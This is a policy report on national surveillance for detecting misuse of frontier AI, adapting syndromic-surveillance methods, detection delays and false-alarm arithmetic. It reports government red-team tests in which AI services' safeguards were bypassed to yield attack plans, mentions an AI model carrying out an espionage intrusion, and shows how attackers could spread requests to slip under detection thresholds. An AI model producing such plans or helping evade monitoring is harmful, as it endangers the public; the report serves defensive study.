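# Designing national surveillance to detect misuse of frontier AI after deployment

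## What would a national system have to detect, and how quickly?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models are trained on large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about biology. The company that builds a model, its developer, usually runs it on computers the company controls and gives customers access through a website, an app or a paid connection to their own software. A model is deployed when people outside the company begin to use it. Some developers instead publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers set by training) and run it without the developer seeing how it is used.

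Misuse here means the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause serious harm, by cyberattack or biological weapon. The harm may fall on a country other than the one that built the model. A deploying country is any country where a model is in use. In most of the world, that model belongs to a foreign company, and the records of its use are held abroad under another country's law. A country in this position may be the first to feel an attack but learn which model was involved only after other countries do.

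This report uses "surveillance" in the public-health sense, to mean the continuous collection and analysis of data in order to act on it. Health authorities have long watched for influenza and food poisoning this way. A national system for detecting AI misuse would apply the same method to records that no health authority now collects, such as a developer's list of suspended accounts or a hospital's computer logs.

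### Why watch after release?

Developers already test their models before release. They have told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that they use red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They also told GAO that they monitor customers for use that breaks company policies. A government would have little reason to add its own monitoring if the tests caught everything.

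Tests before release cannot catch all misuse, partly because testers have to guess what people will try. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and judged the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. What a frontier model can do depends on how a user words the request, which tools a customer connects to it and what other software surrounds it. A test before release covers only some of those conditions. The researchers added that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

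Safeguards can also fail when users try to get past them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that investigators covertly prompted four of the most widely used AI services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026. Each service produced a feasible attack plan, with targets, locations, timing and methods, in less than 12 hours, although GAO cautioned that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Two of the plans involved a vehicle bomb, one a drone attack on the electrical grid and one an attack on the grid with firearms. None involved a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the result applies only partly to those threats, for which safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

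In those tests, the safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, and the investigators then got round them with common techniques. This matters for surveillance because each company had a trace of the attempt, although someone still had to read it, understand it and act on it.

Open-weight models further weaken the case for relying on pre-release controls. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a developer cannot recall such a model after publication, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little more on data they choose). In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) concluded more generally that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to also reduce the harm from capabilities already in circulation.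 Early detection is one way to do this.

How well governments can now detect misuse is uncertain. In March, US Representative Pfluger (2026) wrote to the Government Accountability Office that the speed and scale of AI would challenge the federal government's ability to detect and respond to terrorist threats, and that this challenge was poorly understood.

### Which events do governments fear?

The most direct recent attempt to describe what a surveillance system would need to detect is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a failure has happened and work backwards to its likely causes. Casper and co-authors note that developers, in their own reports, and the risk-assessment teams of the British and American government AI institutes now take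 seriously the possibility that terrorists will use AI in a large cyber, biological or chemical attack. They ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one, and they end with nine falsifiable predictions and two scenarios. The scenarios, which the study labels hypothetical, illustrate how an attack could happen but provide no evidence of how often one will.

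In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper told Pazzanese (2026) that a terrorism incident counted as "major" if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage. These figures came from thresholds in certain frontier AI laws. Casper also expected the model behind such an event to be either open-weight or a closed model (one available only through its developer) with poor safeguards. If that is right, a system that depends entirely on developers' records will miss misuse of open-weight models, one of the two most likely cases.

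The thresholds are useful to lawyers but hard to apply in surveillance. Fifty seriously ill people in one small town would alarm the local hospital, while the same number spread across a large country could go unnoticed. A billion dollars in damage becomes apparent only once the losses have been added up. A surveillance system therefore has to respond to early signs before anyone knows how large an event will become, and many of the events it responds to will never grow.

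Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a cyberattack typical of those people fear, one that shuts down hospitals, blacks out cities and disrupts core government systems. Some analysts doubt that planning should focus on a single spectacular event. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with extremists picking up AI features as these spread through everyday software. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argued for giving conventional attacks about as much attention as weapons of mass destruction. If these analysts are right, a system designed to detect only catastrophic attacks would miss most misuse. Cyberattacks and biological weapons still deserve separate treatment, because with either one a small group could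 do very large harm and some time may pass before the victims know that anything is wrong.

### From planning to harm

A criminal group that wants to cripple a regional hospital company and demand a ransom might start planning by asking a model about weaknesses in the software that hospitals use. If the group uses a developer's own service, the developer has a record of the conversation and can examine it, but no outsider can see it if the group runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The group then prepares by writing malicious code and renting servers from which to launch the attack. The cloud host, which rents out the servers, knows who paid and can see unusual traffic, but it usually has little idea what a customer's programs are for.

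The intruders then enter the hospital's network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw the hospital has not yet fixed. From this point the attacked organisation is best placed to observe them, since its own computers record logins and connections. Intruders seldom arrive on the machine they want to reach. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a standard sequence in which they obtain further credentials, gain administrator privileges and move from machine to machine. Each step can leave a record in the hospital's logs. The harm comes last, when screens lock, operations stop and ambulances go elsewhere. By then the health service and the public can see the attack too.

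A developer may now see more of the later steps in this chain than it once did. When a model only answers questions, the developer sees little beyond the planning. But when a model carries out the intrusion itself, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the commands for each later step also pass through the developer's computers.

AI also appears to be shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, as the Five Eyes cyber security chiefs warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They told organisations to assume that breaches will occur and to concentrate on fast containment and recovery. That advice only works if someone notices the breach.

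Different organizations could detect preparations for a biological attack. Suppose a small group wants to release a disease-causing organism in a city. It might again begin by questioning a model. If the model is hosted, its developer could see the questions, but they may look much like those of a student or a vaccine researcher, because knowledge about dangerous organisms is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The group then needs materials. If it orders genetic material, the DNA synthesis company sees the sequence and the customer's name, and can refuse the order or report it. Later work in a private room leaves no log on anyone else's computer, and may go unnoticed for weeks or months unless a colleague grows suspicious or an accident happens.

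The release can also go unnoticed. People who have inhaled or swallowed the organism feel well during the incubation period, between infection and the first symptoms. When they fall ill, they go to pharmacies, family doctors and emergency departments with fever or a cough, and the health service becomes the main way to detect the release. Syndromic surveillance, which tracks such nonspecific symptoms before any diagnosis, may pick up a rise in cases. Otherwise, the release goes unrecognized until a laboratory identifies an organism that should not be there.

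The hospital company has a chance to notice intruders before they do serious damage, whereas the health service normally gets its first evidence from people who are already sick. The health service can still prevent a great deal of harm by treating others who were exposed and, if the disease is contagious, by slowing its spread. Because this evidence arrives late, anything the developer or the DNA synthesis company noticed earlier is very valuable in a biological attack.

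Each of these observers has only part of the evidence, and that part can be misleading. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a user who asked the company's model to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A developer that stops investigating after a refusal may miss a plot that continues elsewhere.

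### Four delays and one window

Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to its recognition by someone able to act. Recognition by itself stops nothing, so the count used here runs on until somebody does act, and it has four parts:

1. From the event to the first trace, when some record or symptom first exists that a person could in principle notice.
2. From trace to alarm, when a person or a program marks the trace as suspicious.
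3. From alarm to verification, when someone establishes that the alarm is real.
4. From verification to action, when someone with the authority to do so disconnects a network, closes an account or hands out medicine.

The four parts must add up to less than the intervention window, which is the time from the start of the event until action can no longer prevent most of the harm. A country may be fast enough for one kind of attack but too slow for another, and a delay in one part can cancel the time saved in the part before it.

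To illustrate the test, suppose intruders enter a hospital company's network at 8 a.m. on Monday and will be ready to lock its files at 8 a.m. on Friday, 96 hours later. Disconnecting the important systems takes six hours, so the staff have a window of 90 hours in which to start.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Event to first trace | A server records a login from an unfamiliar place | 1 |
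| Trace to alarm | The record lies unread until a program links it to two later ones | 55 |
| Alarm to verification | An analyst tries to reach the account's owner, who is on leave | 20 |
| Verification to action | Managers debate switching off systems that the wards are using | 16 |
| Total | | 92 |

The hospital acts two hours too late. The first trace exists within an hour, so better recording equipment would save at most one hour. A warning from another victim about the same intruders might cut the 55 hours to 20, which would leave ample time. Letting the analyst disconnect systems without waiting for a meeting would also be enough, but it would cause some needless shutdowns on nights when the analyst is wrong.

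These calculations follow two conventions. First, the clock starts at the first entry for a network intrusion, at the release of the organism for a biological attack, and at the first harmful request for a developer's own monitoring. Noticing something earlier, such as a suspicious DNA order, gives extra time to respond. Second, the window closes before the harm is complete, because the response takes time to work. For example, medicine that was ordered promptly is still too late if it is in a warehouse when patients need it.

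The second and third parts of the delay depend heavily on how readily the system raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, because a system that reacts to fainter signs will also react to more innocent ones. The person who receives the alarms cares most about positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real events. When real events are very rare, this share can be low even in a good system, and staff who have chased many false alarms tend to take longer to handle the next one.

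Network defenders measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a computer network before being detected. Dwell time does not include the response, so a short dwell time does not guarantee that the hospital, or anyone else, acted in time.

### Noticing the attack and establishing that AI helped

Everything so far concerns noticing that an attack is under way. Establishing that AI helped is a separate task that requires different evidence and has a longer timescale.

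Responders can do most of their work without knowing whether an AI model was involved. Hospitals disconnect the same machines and doctors prescribe the same drugs either way. A system that waited for proof of AI involvement before raising an alarm would use up the time available to intervene on a question that rarely changes the response. The important exception is an intrusion that a hosted model is itself carrying out. The developer can interrupt that attack by closing the account, so learning of the AI's role quickly helps to stop the harm.

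A developer that does not know which requests got past its safeguards cannot fix them, and the next group can use the same trick. Governments also need this information to decide whether to change the rules on testing, reporting or the release of open-weight models. They also need to know how much the AI contributed, which is harder to establish than whether an attacker used it. In the GAO tests, the services provided no new information, but within hours they assembled workable plans from material that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to put together. An investigator who finds a chatbot on a suspect's phone can show that the suspect used it, but has yet to show that the attack would have failed, or come later, without it.

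It can take a long time to learn whether safeguards failed. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. The shooting had taken place just over a year earlier, according to *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026). A year's delay would make an alarm worthless but is tolerable for an inquiry into safeguards, although the same weakness could cause more harm if it stays unfixed in the meantime.

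With open-weight models there may be no company records, and investigators have to rely on seized computers or on what people tell them. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said in interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Official counts of AI-enabled attacks will therefore tend to be late and too low, and to over-represent models whose developers keep logs.

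## How does syndromic surveillance find an attack in noisy health data?

Health departments have worked for 25 years on a problem similar to detecting AI misuse. They look for the first signs of a rare attack in records that consist almost entirely of ordinary illness. Researchers have tested these methods against simulated attacks, and the results show how much earlier such a system can detect an attack and how many false alarms come with that earlier detection.

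### The parts of a system

Syndromic surveillance systems use different data and statistics, but *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (Nordin, Goodman and colleagues, 2005) identified five parts they all share: a fast but nonspecific indicator of illness, an expected count for each day, a detection rule, a threshold for action and a procedure for investigating alarms.

Syndromic surveillance usually tracks visits to emergency departments or clinics for complaints such as cough or fever. Some systems add pharmacy sales, school absences or orders for laboratory tests. A clinic can report a cough the same day, whereas a laboratory may need days to identify the organism. But nearly all coughs come from colds, influenza and other everyday causes.

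Analysts can call a day's count high only if they know what to expect for that weekday and season. *Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* describes a Massachusetts system that compares each day with the same weekday in the same month of earlier years. On Monday 4 March 2002, about 1.09 of every 1,000 health-plan members saw a doctor for an upper respiratory infection. The average for Mondays in March had been 1.15 in 1999 and 1.25 in 2000, so the day was unremarkable. These averages mislead when an ordinary epidemic comes early. Jeffries reported in *Flu’s early surge sends ED visits up 42% in 1 week* (2026) that an early influenza surge raised US emergency department visits by 42% in one week.

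The detection rule scores the gap between observed and expected visits, and a score that reaches the threshold raises an alarm that staff must check. In New York City, analysts first read the individual visit records behind the alarm and check for odd patterns in patients' ages or arrival times, then contact the hospital if the cluster still looks suspicious (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*). Other health departments check the data for errors, compare the data with a second source or ask the affected hospitals to send their next reports early. Only a few alarms lead to a full investigation with new interviews and samples.

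### From the anthrax letters to a national programme

Before 2001, US health departments learned of most outbreaks from doctors and laboratories, who reported diagnosed cases or telephoned about clusters of illness. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went through the US mail. Waiting for a diagnosis could delay a department's response by days. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues explained in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that the threat of terrorism and the growing supply of electronic health records together led departments to build new systems.

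US health agencies built syndromic surveillance systems quickly. The Washington, DC, data analysed in *Early detection of influenza outbreaks* (Griffin, Jain and colleagues, 2009) begin on 11 September 2001. The Massachusetts system issued its first daily report on 25 October, and New York City started its own system that autumn. By 2003, about 100 state and local health jurisdictions were running some form of syndromic surveillance. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a national system called BioSense for more than $75 million (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, 2006).

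Evidence that the systems worked came more slowly. In *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance*, Sosin and DeThomasis reviewed 99 abstracts submitted to a national conference in 2003. Only 35 were mainly about evaluating a system. Of those, a third contained no data, a fifth addressed how quickly the system detected anything, and none estimated whether early detection had improved anyone's health. Conference abstracts are a poor sample of health departments' activity, but these came from the departments and universities most willing to present their work.

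BioSense has since become the National Syndromic Surveillance Program. A hospital sends records without patients' names to its state or local health department, or to a regional data exchange, which forwards them to a national platform that analysts at every level of government can use. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, more than 7,500 health care facilities contribute, including 85% of US emergency departments, and the data are available within 24 hours of a visit. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets targets of including 86% of emergency departments and having AI tools that compare emergency visits, laboratory results and case reports.

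Terrorism is now a small part of the work. CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* describes a February 2026 symposium where practitioners discussed respiratory illness, drug use, violence, injuries and environmental hazards. These everyday uses help justify a system that may run for decades without an attack to detect. Other countries run similar services. In December 2023, Germany added stomach and bowel infections to its automated emergency department reports to complement slower laboratory reports, according to *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections*.

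### Adding up small excesses

One widely used detection rule comes from factories. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, trace it to work in 1954 by the statistician E. S. Page, and manufacturers still use it to notice when a production process drifts. It keeps a running total, or cumulative sum, of how far each day's count exceeds what is normal:

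S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of visits on day t, m is the expected number, k is an allowance for chance, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. On an ordinary day x(t) is close to m, so subtracting k lowers the total. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long quiet spell would build up a deficit that delayed the detection of an outbreak. The total reaches the threshold only after several high days close together or one very high day.

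Suppose a city expects 100 visits a day for respiratory complaints, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day scatter) of 10, and sets k at 5. An attack then adds 5, 15, 25 and 35 visits on successive days. Without random scatter, the total changes as follows.

| Day | Extra visits | Visits, x(t) | Change, x(t) − 105 | Running total, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 115 | 10 | 10 |
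| 3 | 25 | 125 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 135 | 30 | 60 |

The alarm comes on day 3 if the threshold is 20 and on day 4 if it is 40. Real counts fluctuate, so either alarm could come earlier or later.

The lower threshold saves a day but gives more false alarms, and a formula by the statistician David Siegmund estimates how many. It needs the allowance and the threshold in standard deviations, K and H. With b = H + 1.166, the average number of days between false alarms is

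(e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / (2K²)

In the example, K is 0.5. A threshold of 20 visits is two standard deviations, which makes b 3.166 and the time between false alarms about 39 days. A threshold of 40 makes b 5.166 and the time between false alarms about 338 days. The higher threshold adds one day of delay but makes the time between false alarms almost nine times as long.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with more than 130 visits, three standard deviations above the mean. It would also catch this attack on day 4, with a false alarm only about every 740 days. The running total detects a small but lasting excess sooner. If an outbreak adds ten visits every day, the single-day rule takes 44 days on average to raise an alarm, while the running total with a threshold of 40 takes about eight. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that practitioners often combine both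 kinds of rule for this reason.

Siegmund's formula assumes that daily counts follow a normal distribution and are independent of one another. Health data break the independence assumption, since a bad week for influenza contains several busy days in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a rule designed to produce one false alarm every 200 days produces one every 38 days when neighbouring days are moderately correlated (a coefficient of 0.5). The usual remedy is to forecast each day's count from recent days and apply the running total to the forecast errors, which are closer to independent.

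Textbooks advise setting k at half the increase one wants to detect, but this assumes that visits jump to a new level and stay there, while outbreaks usually grow. Griffin and colleagues therefore chose k by testing values on Washington's data. Half the average daily count worked best for hospitals with more than about five cases a day. Hospitals with fewer cases needed one and a half times the average, because small counts vary more in proportion to their size.

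### A thousand series at once

A national system splits its data by place, age and symptom, because an outbreak in one town is too small to notice in a national total. Each series produces its own false alarms, so 1,000 local series would produce an average of about three a day (1,000 ÷ 338) at the higher threshold and about 26 at the lower one.

Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019) report in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* that the software used by England's service analysed more than 12,000 data series a day from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone helpline, and produced about 100 alarms a day. About one alarm in 1,000, or one every ten days, called for public-health action, and another six in 1,000 needed further monitoring.

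The service sorts alarms in two stages. An analyst first scores each alarm on how large the excess is, whether it repeats a recent alarm, whether several data sources show it, and whether it goes against the national trend. If the score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist (a specialist in how disease spreads) usually considers the season, the geography, the patients' ages and any increase in severity. Lake and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on 67,505 past alarms. It identified 51.5% of the alarms that epidemiologists had considered worth an alert. The classifier could help analysts decide which alarms to read first, but it would miss too many important ones to replace the analysts.

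A system can look more or less wasteful depending partly on what counts as a useful alarm. In Ontario, local health agencies took some kind of action on 48% of 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness, according to *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*. England's figure of 0.1% is based on a much stricter test. Some systems have produced no useful alarms by any measure. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data* describes a system that searched emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. The system raised 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, all of them false. Health officials decided that five a month was too many, and the operators tightened the rule for raising an alarm.

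Detection rules also do worse on real data than the worked example suggests. Mathes and colleagues added 300 simulated outbreaks to two years of real emergency visits in New York City and compared six rules. They set each rule to a specificity of 95%, or about one false alarm every 20 days in each series. The best rule, a forecasting method that weights recent days most heavily, detected 19% of the outbreaks, while the cumulative sum detected under 2%. Most of these outbreaks were very small, adding an average of 6 to 20 visits a day to series that normally ran from 144 to 793. The two best methods caught 95% of large outbreaks that fell on a single day, but the cumulative sum caught only 10%. At most 7% of any rule's alarms were correct. Real outbreaks that happened to be in the data counted as false alarms, so the rules were somewhat better than these results suggest.

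### An anthrax release at a shopping mall

No country has suffered enough covert biological attacks to test a surveillance system against them, so researchers simulate an attack and add the simulated patients to real health records. Nordin and colleagues were the first to do this rigorously with a system already in operation. The system covered 20 clinics around Minneapolis, with about 250,000 patients, or 9% of the area's population. The researchers assumed that someone had released anthrax spores into the ventilation of the Mall of America, a large shopping centre nearby, and that everyone inside was equally exposed. They based the timing of the illness on records from Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, where spores escaped from a military laboratory in 1979.

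The simulations used infection rates from 4% to 100%, where the infection rate is the share of that day's visitors who later saw a doctor with respiratory symptoms. Each rate had 1,000 simulations, run on random dates in a year of real data. The detection rule searched for groups of neighbouring postcodes with unusually many cases over one to three days. One of the two thresholds tested would be crossed by chance about four times a year, and the other once in two years.

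With the lower threshold and an infection rate of 40%, the system detected a quarter of the releases by day 6, three quarters by day 7 and all of them by day 8. At 20% it detected 926 of the 1,000 releases, or 845 with the higher threshold. At 4% it detected only 57, or 7 with the higher threshold. The system would therefore probably have missed a small attack with either threshold.

Detection depended heavily on the date of the attack. At an infection rate of 16%, the system detected 87% of summer releases but only 53% of those in winter, when colds and influenza filled the clinics. It caught every release on a Saturday or Sunday but only 35% of those on a Tuesday. Only four of the 20 clinics opened at weekends, so weekend counts were normally low and an outbreak that peaked then stood out.

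Nordin and colleagues also estimated that a system covering 36% of the population would perform as well at an infection rate of 10% as the existing system did at 40%. Both cases add the same number of extra patients to the data, because four times the coverage offsets a quarter of the infection rate. However, a system with four times as many patients also records more ordinary coughs, and the identical results suggest that the simulation left out this increase. Wider coverage helps, but probably by less than the estimate implies.

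In the same journal issue, three CDC scientists, Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer (2005), questioned whether the system was fast enough. In *Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks*, they calculated that an infection rate of 15% would mean about 19,000 cases among the mall's visitors and workers. On their reading of the simulation, the system would detect 20% of such releases by day 4 and half by day 5. More than 100 people would already be ill on day 2, and doctors could correctly diagnose at least one of them by day 4. By then hospitals would be seeing hundreds of patients.

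Kaufmann and colleagues' dates are hard to reconcile with Nordin's account, in which only a quarter of releases had caused an alarm by day 6, even at the much higher rate of 40%. On those figures, the doctors' lead would be even longer. In their reply, Kaufmann and colleagues also pointed out that a statistical alarm doesn't identify the disease or its source. Investigators have to establish both before anyone can give the right people the right medicine. Kaufmann and colleagues still thought such systems might help find other patients and trace the place of exposure after the first diagnosis.

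### Software against doctors

Buckeridge and colleagues compared detection by doctors with detection by an automated system in the same simulation. They modelled outdoor anthrax releases of three sizes near Norfolk, Virginia, which infected an average of 15,000, 31,000 and 49,000 people. Each simulated patient fell ill, and might then see a doctor and have a blood sample taken. The doctors detected the outbreak when the first blood culture, a routine laboratory test, came back positive for anthrax. For the automated system, the researchers added the patients' visits to real clinic records, forecast each day's total visits and applied a cumulative sum to the forecast errors.

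Doctors took 3.7 to 4.1 days on average to detect a release, and they detected the largest one soonest. The software's results depended on how many false alarms its users would accept. The ranges below cover the three release sizes.

| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Releases detected by the software | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Average time from release to alarm | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |
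| Releases that it detected before the doctors | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time saved | 1.0–1.1 days | about 8 hours |

A health department had to investigate a false alarm every ten days to detect an attack one day sooner than doctors would. With the stricter setting, the software was usually slower than the doctors, although it was still faster in about a quarter of cases. Some departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, and Buckeridge and colleagues observed that this delay could cancel the whole benefit.

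Anthrax may be the hardest disease for the software to detect before doctors do, because a blood culture they already order will identify the organism definitively. Doctors would take longer to identify a disease without such a test, so an early statistical alarm would be more useful. The simulation allowed for cultures that the laboratory never identified, but it counted the outbreak as detected at the first positive result and added no time for reporting it. Even an eight-hour lead could matter if starting treatment quickly prevents many deaths, but only if there is a plan for responding to the alarm.

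### How to judge such a system

By 2004 a CDC working group had concluded that health departments needed a common way to measure all this. Its framework, by Buehler and colleagues, concentrates on timeliness and validity. It measures timeliness from exposure to the start of a public-health intervention, so a week-long investigation counts as delay even if the alarm was fast. It also marks milestones between those two points, which fit the four delays used throughout this report.

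| Part of the delay | Milestones in the CDC framework | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to first trace | Exposure, symptoms, a visit or purchase, an entry in a record | A long incubation period; patients who wait before seeking care |
| Trace to alarm | Processing by the hospital, transfer to the health department, analysis, automated alert | Records sent weekly instead of daily; a high threshold |
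| Alarm to verification | Start of an investigation | Several systems that give different pictures |
| Verification to action | Start of an intervention | Treatment that requires a firm diagnosis |

The milestones show where money would help. The national programme's 24-hour data delivery shortens the time between a trace appearing in the data and the alarm, but it doesn't shorten the days before infected people feel ill.

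The framework assesses validity, or whether the alarms are right, by a system's sensitivity, its positive predictive value and its negative predictive value, which is the probability that no outbreak is under way when the system raises no alarm. Officials who want to reassure the public after a threat depend on the negative predictive value. To measure sensitivity, a department needs an independent way to learn about outbreaks its system missed. It also has to define an outbreak, because an unusual count alone does not establish that one occurred. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, reviewed 63 evaluations and found that researchers most often relied on expert judgement to decide which outbreaks were real, although experts disagree.

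Buehler and colleagues wrote that as long as attacks are extremely rare, the positive predictive value for terrorism "will remain near zero", whatever rule a department uses. They therefore recommended testing systems on natural outbreaks, such as the start of the influenza season, and on simulated outbreaks added to historical data. They also asked departments to record every alarm, how staff responded, what the response cost, and how the department learned of each outbreak the system missed. One question on their list is whether a department ignored a real event because false alarms had made its staff complacent.

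### What carries over to AI misuse

A developer that counts suspicious requests, or a hospital company that counts failed logins, can use much of this directly. It needs an expected count that adjusts for weekdays and holidays, a threshold chosen with a stated number of false alarms in mind, and a written procedure for who investigates, what they check first and when they may act. England's two-stage scoring would suit a security team about as well as a health service. These organisations can also run similar simulations by adding invented attacks to real records and measuring how many the staff find and how long they take.

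The statistics carry over less well because attackers, unlike germs, can study the detection rule. In the worked example, 80 extra visits over four days caused an alarm by day 4. Suppose instead that the counts are suspicious requests to an AI model, and that an attacker spreads 80 of them over 40 days, two a day. The running total with a threshold of 40 would take about 100 days on average to raise an alarm, by Siegmund's approximation, so the attacker would probably finish first. Spreading the requests across several accounts or several developers' models would leave even fewer traces in each.

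AI use also lacks the steady background on which expected counts depend. A health department can learn the yearly winter pattern from old records, but a developer's traffic changes whenever it releases a model, adds a feature or gains a large customer. If ordinary growth lifts a daily count from 100 to 110 and nobody updates the mean, the same rule will raise a false alarm in about eight days. Updating the mean every few days avoids this, but the system then treats a slowly growing attack as part of normal use. *An automated, broad-based, near real time public health surveillance system* reports a related problem in New South Wales, where a surveillance system that compared each day with a very recent one missed outbreaks of diarrhoea and whooping cough early in its operation. There may be no count at all for open-weight models.

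The biggest difference between syndromic surveillance and monitoring for AI misuse is that a single case of misuse may matter. Syndromic surveillance finds groups of patients, and Buehler and colleagues stated that systems for detecting terrorism are not meant to catch single cases or small outbreaks. One extra visit barely changes the running total. But one person who gets useful help from an AI model with a biological weapon could eventually cause thousands of illnesses, and their requests would not stand out in any count that day.

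Public health also has a method for single cases. Doctors in many countries report every patient with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, because it may be the first sign of polio. Investigators follow up each report without waiting for a cluster. This works because the sign is serious and uncommon enough for them to check every case. A developer could treat certain requests the same way if few innocent users make them.

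## How many false alarms and missed cases should a country expect?

A developer can follow up every suspicious user, as doctors do with possible polio cases, only if few enough innocent users set off the same alarm. In a large country, even an accurate screen can flag very many innocent users.

### Screening 100 million accounts

Suppose a country's residents hold 100 million accounts with AI developers, and 100 of those accounts belong to people planning a serious attack. A screen with 99% sensitivity flags 99 of those 100 accounts. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags one in 1,000 harmless accounts, or about 100,000 in all. So only about 0.1% of the alarms are real.

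Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) of any such screen. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of accounts that belong to attackers, s the sensitivity and c the specificity:

PPV = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that belong to attackers and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the harmless accounts that also set one off. Because p is so small here, the PPV depends almost entirely on 1 − c, the false-alarm rate. With perfect sensitivity, the system would find one more attacker, but the PPV would stay at 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the PPV to about 1%.

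The figure of 100 attackers is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate. With 1,000 attackers, about 1% of the alarms would be real, and with ten, about 0.01%. A country with 5 million accounts and the same proportion of attackers would have five attackers and 5,000 false alarms. It would have fewer alarms to investigate, but the same share of them would be real.

### The same problem in computer security

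Network defenders faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each affect about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are relevant. That base rate is 20 times higher than in the example above.

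If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, the security officer gets, by Axelsson's count, about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% are real.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its sensitivity does. He doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions. He also believed that an officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, even if there were few enough to check. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the frequencies in his argument, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. People who have tried to answer the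 argument accept the arithmetic and change either what happens after the first alarm or what the system counts as an alarm.

### Adding a second check

If investigators run a second check on the flagged accounts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, about 89 of the 99 attackers and about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless accounts will remain flagged. About 8% of the remaining alarms are real, but the second check misses ten attackers whom the first screen had caught.

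This result assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check repeated every mistake of the first, it would remove no false alarms. In practice, many of the harmless accounts would belong to people such as vaccine researchers, whose questions resemble an attacker's, and a second program that reads the same text will probably flag them again. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 harmless accounts belong to such people and that the second check flags half of them. It then passes on about 10,800 harmless accounts instead of 1,000, and only 0.8% of the alarms are real.

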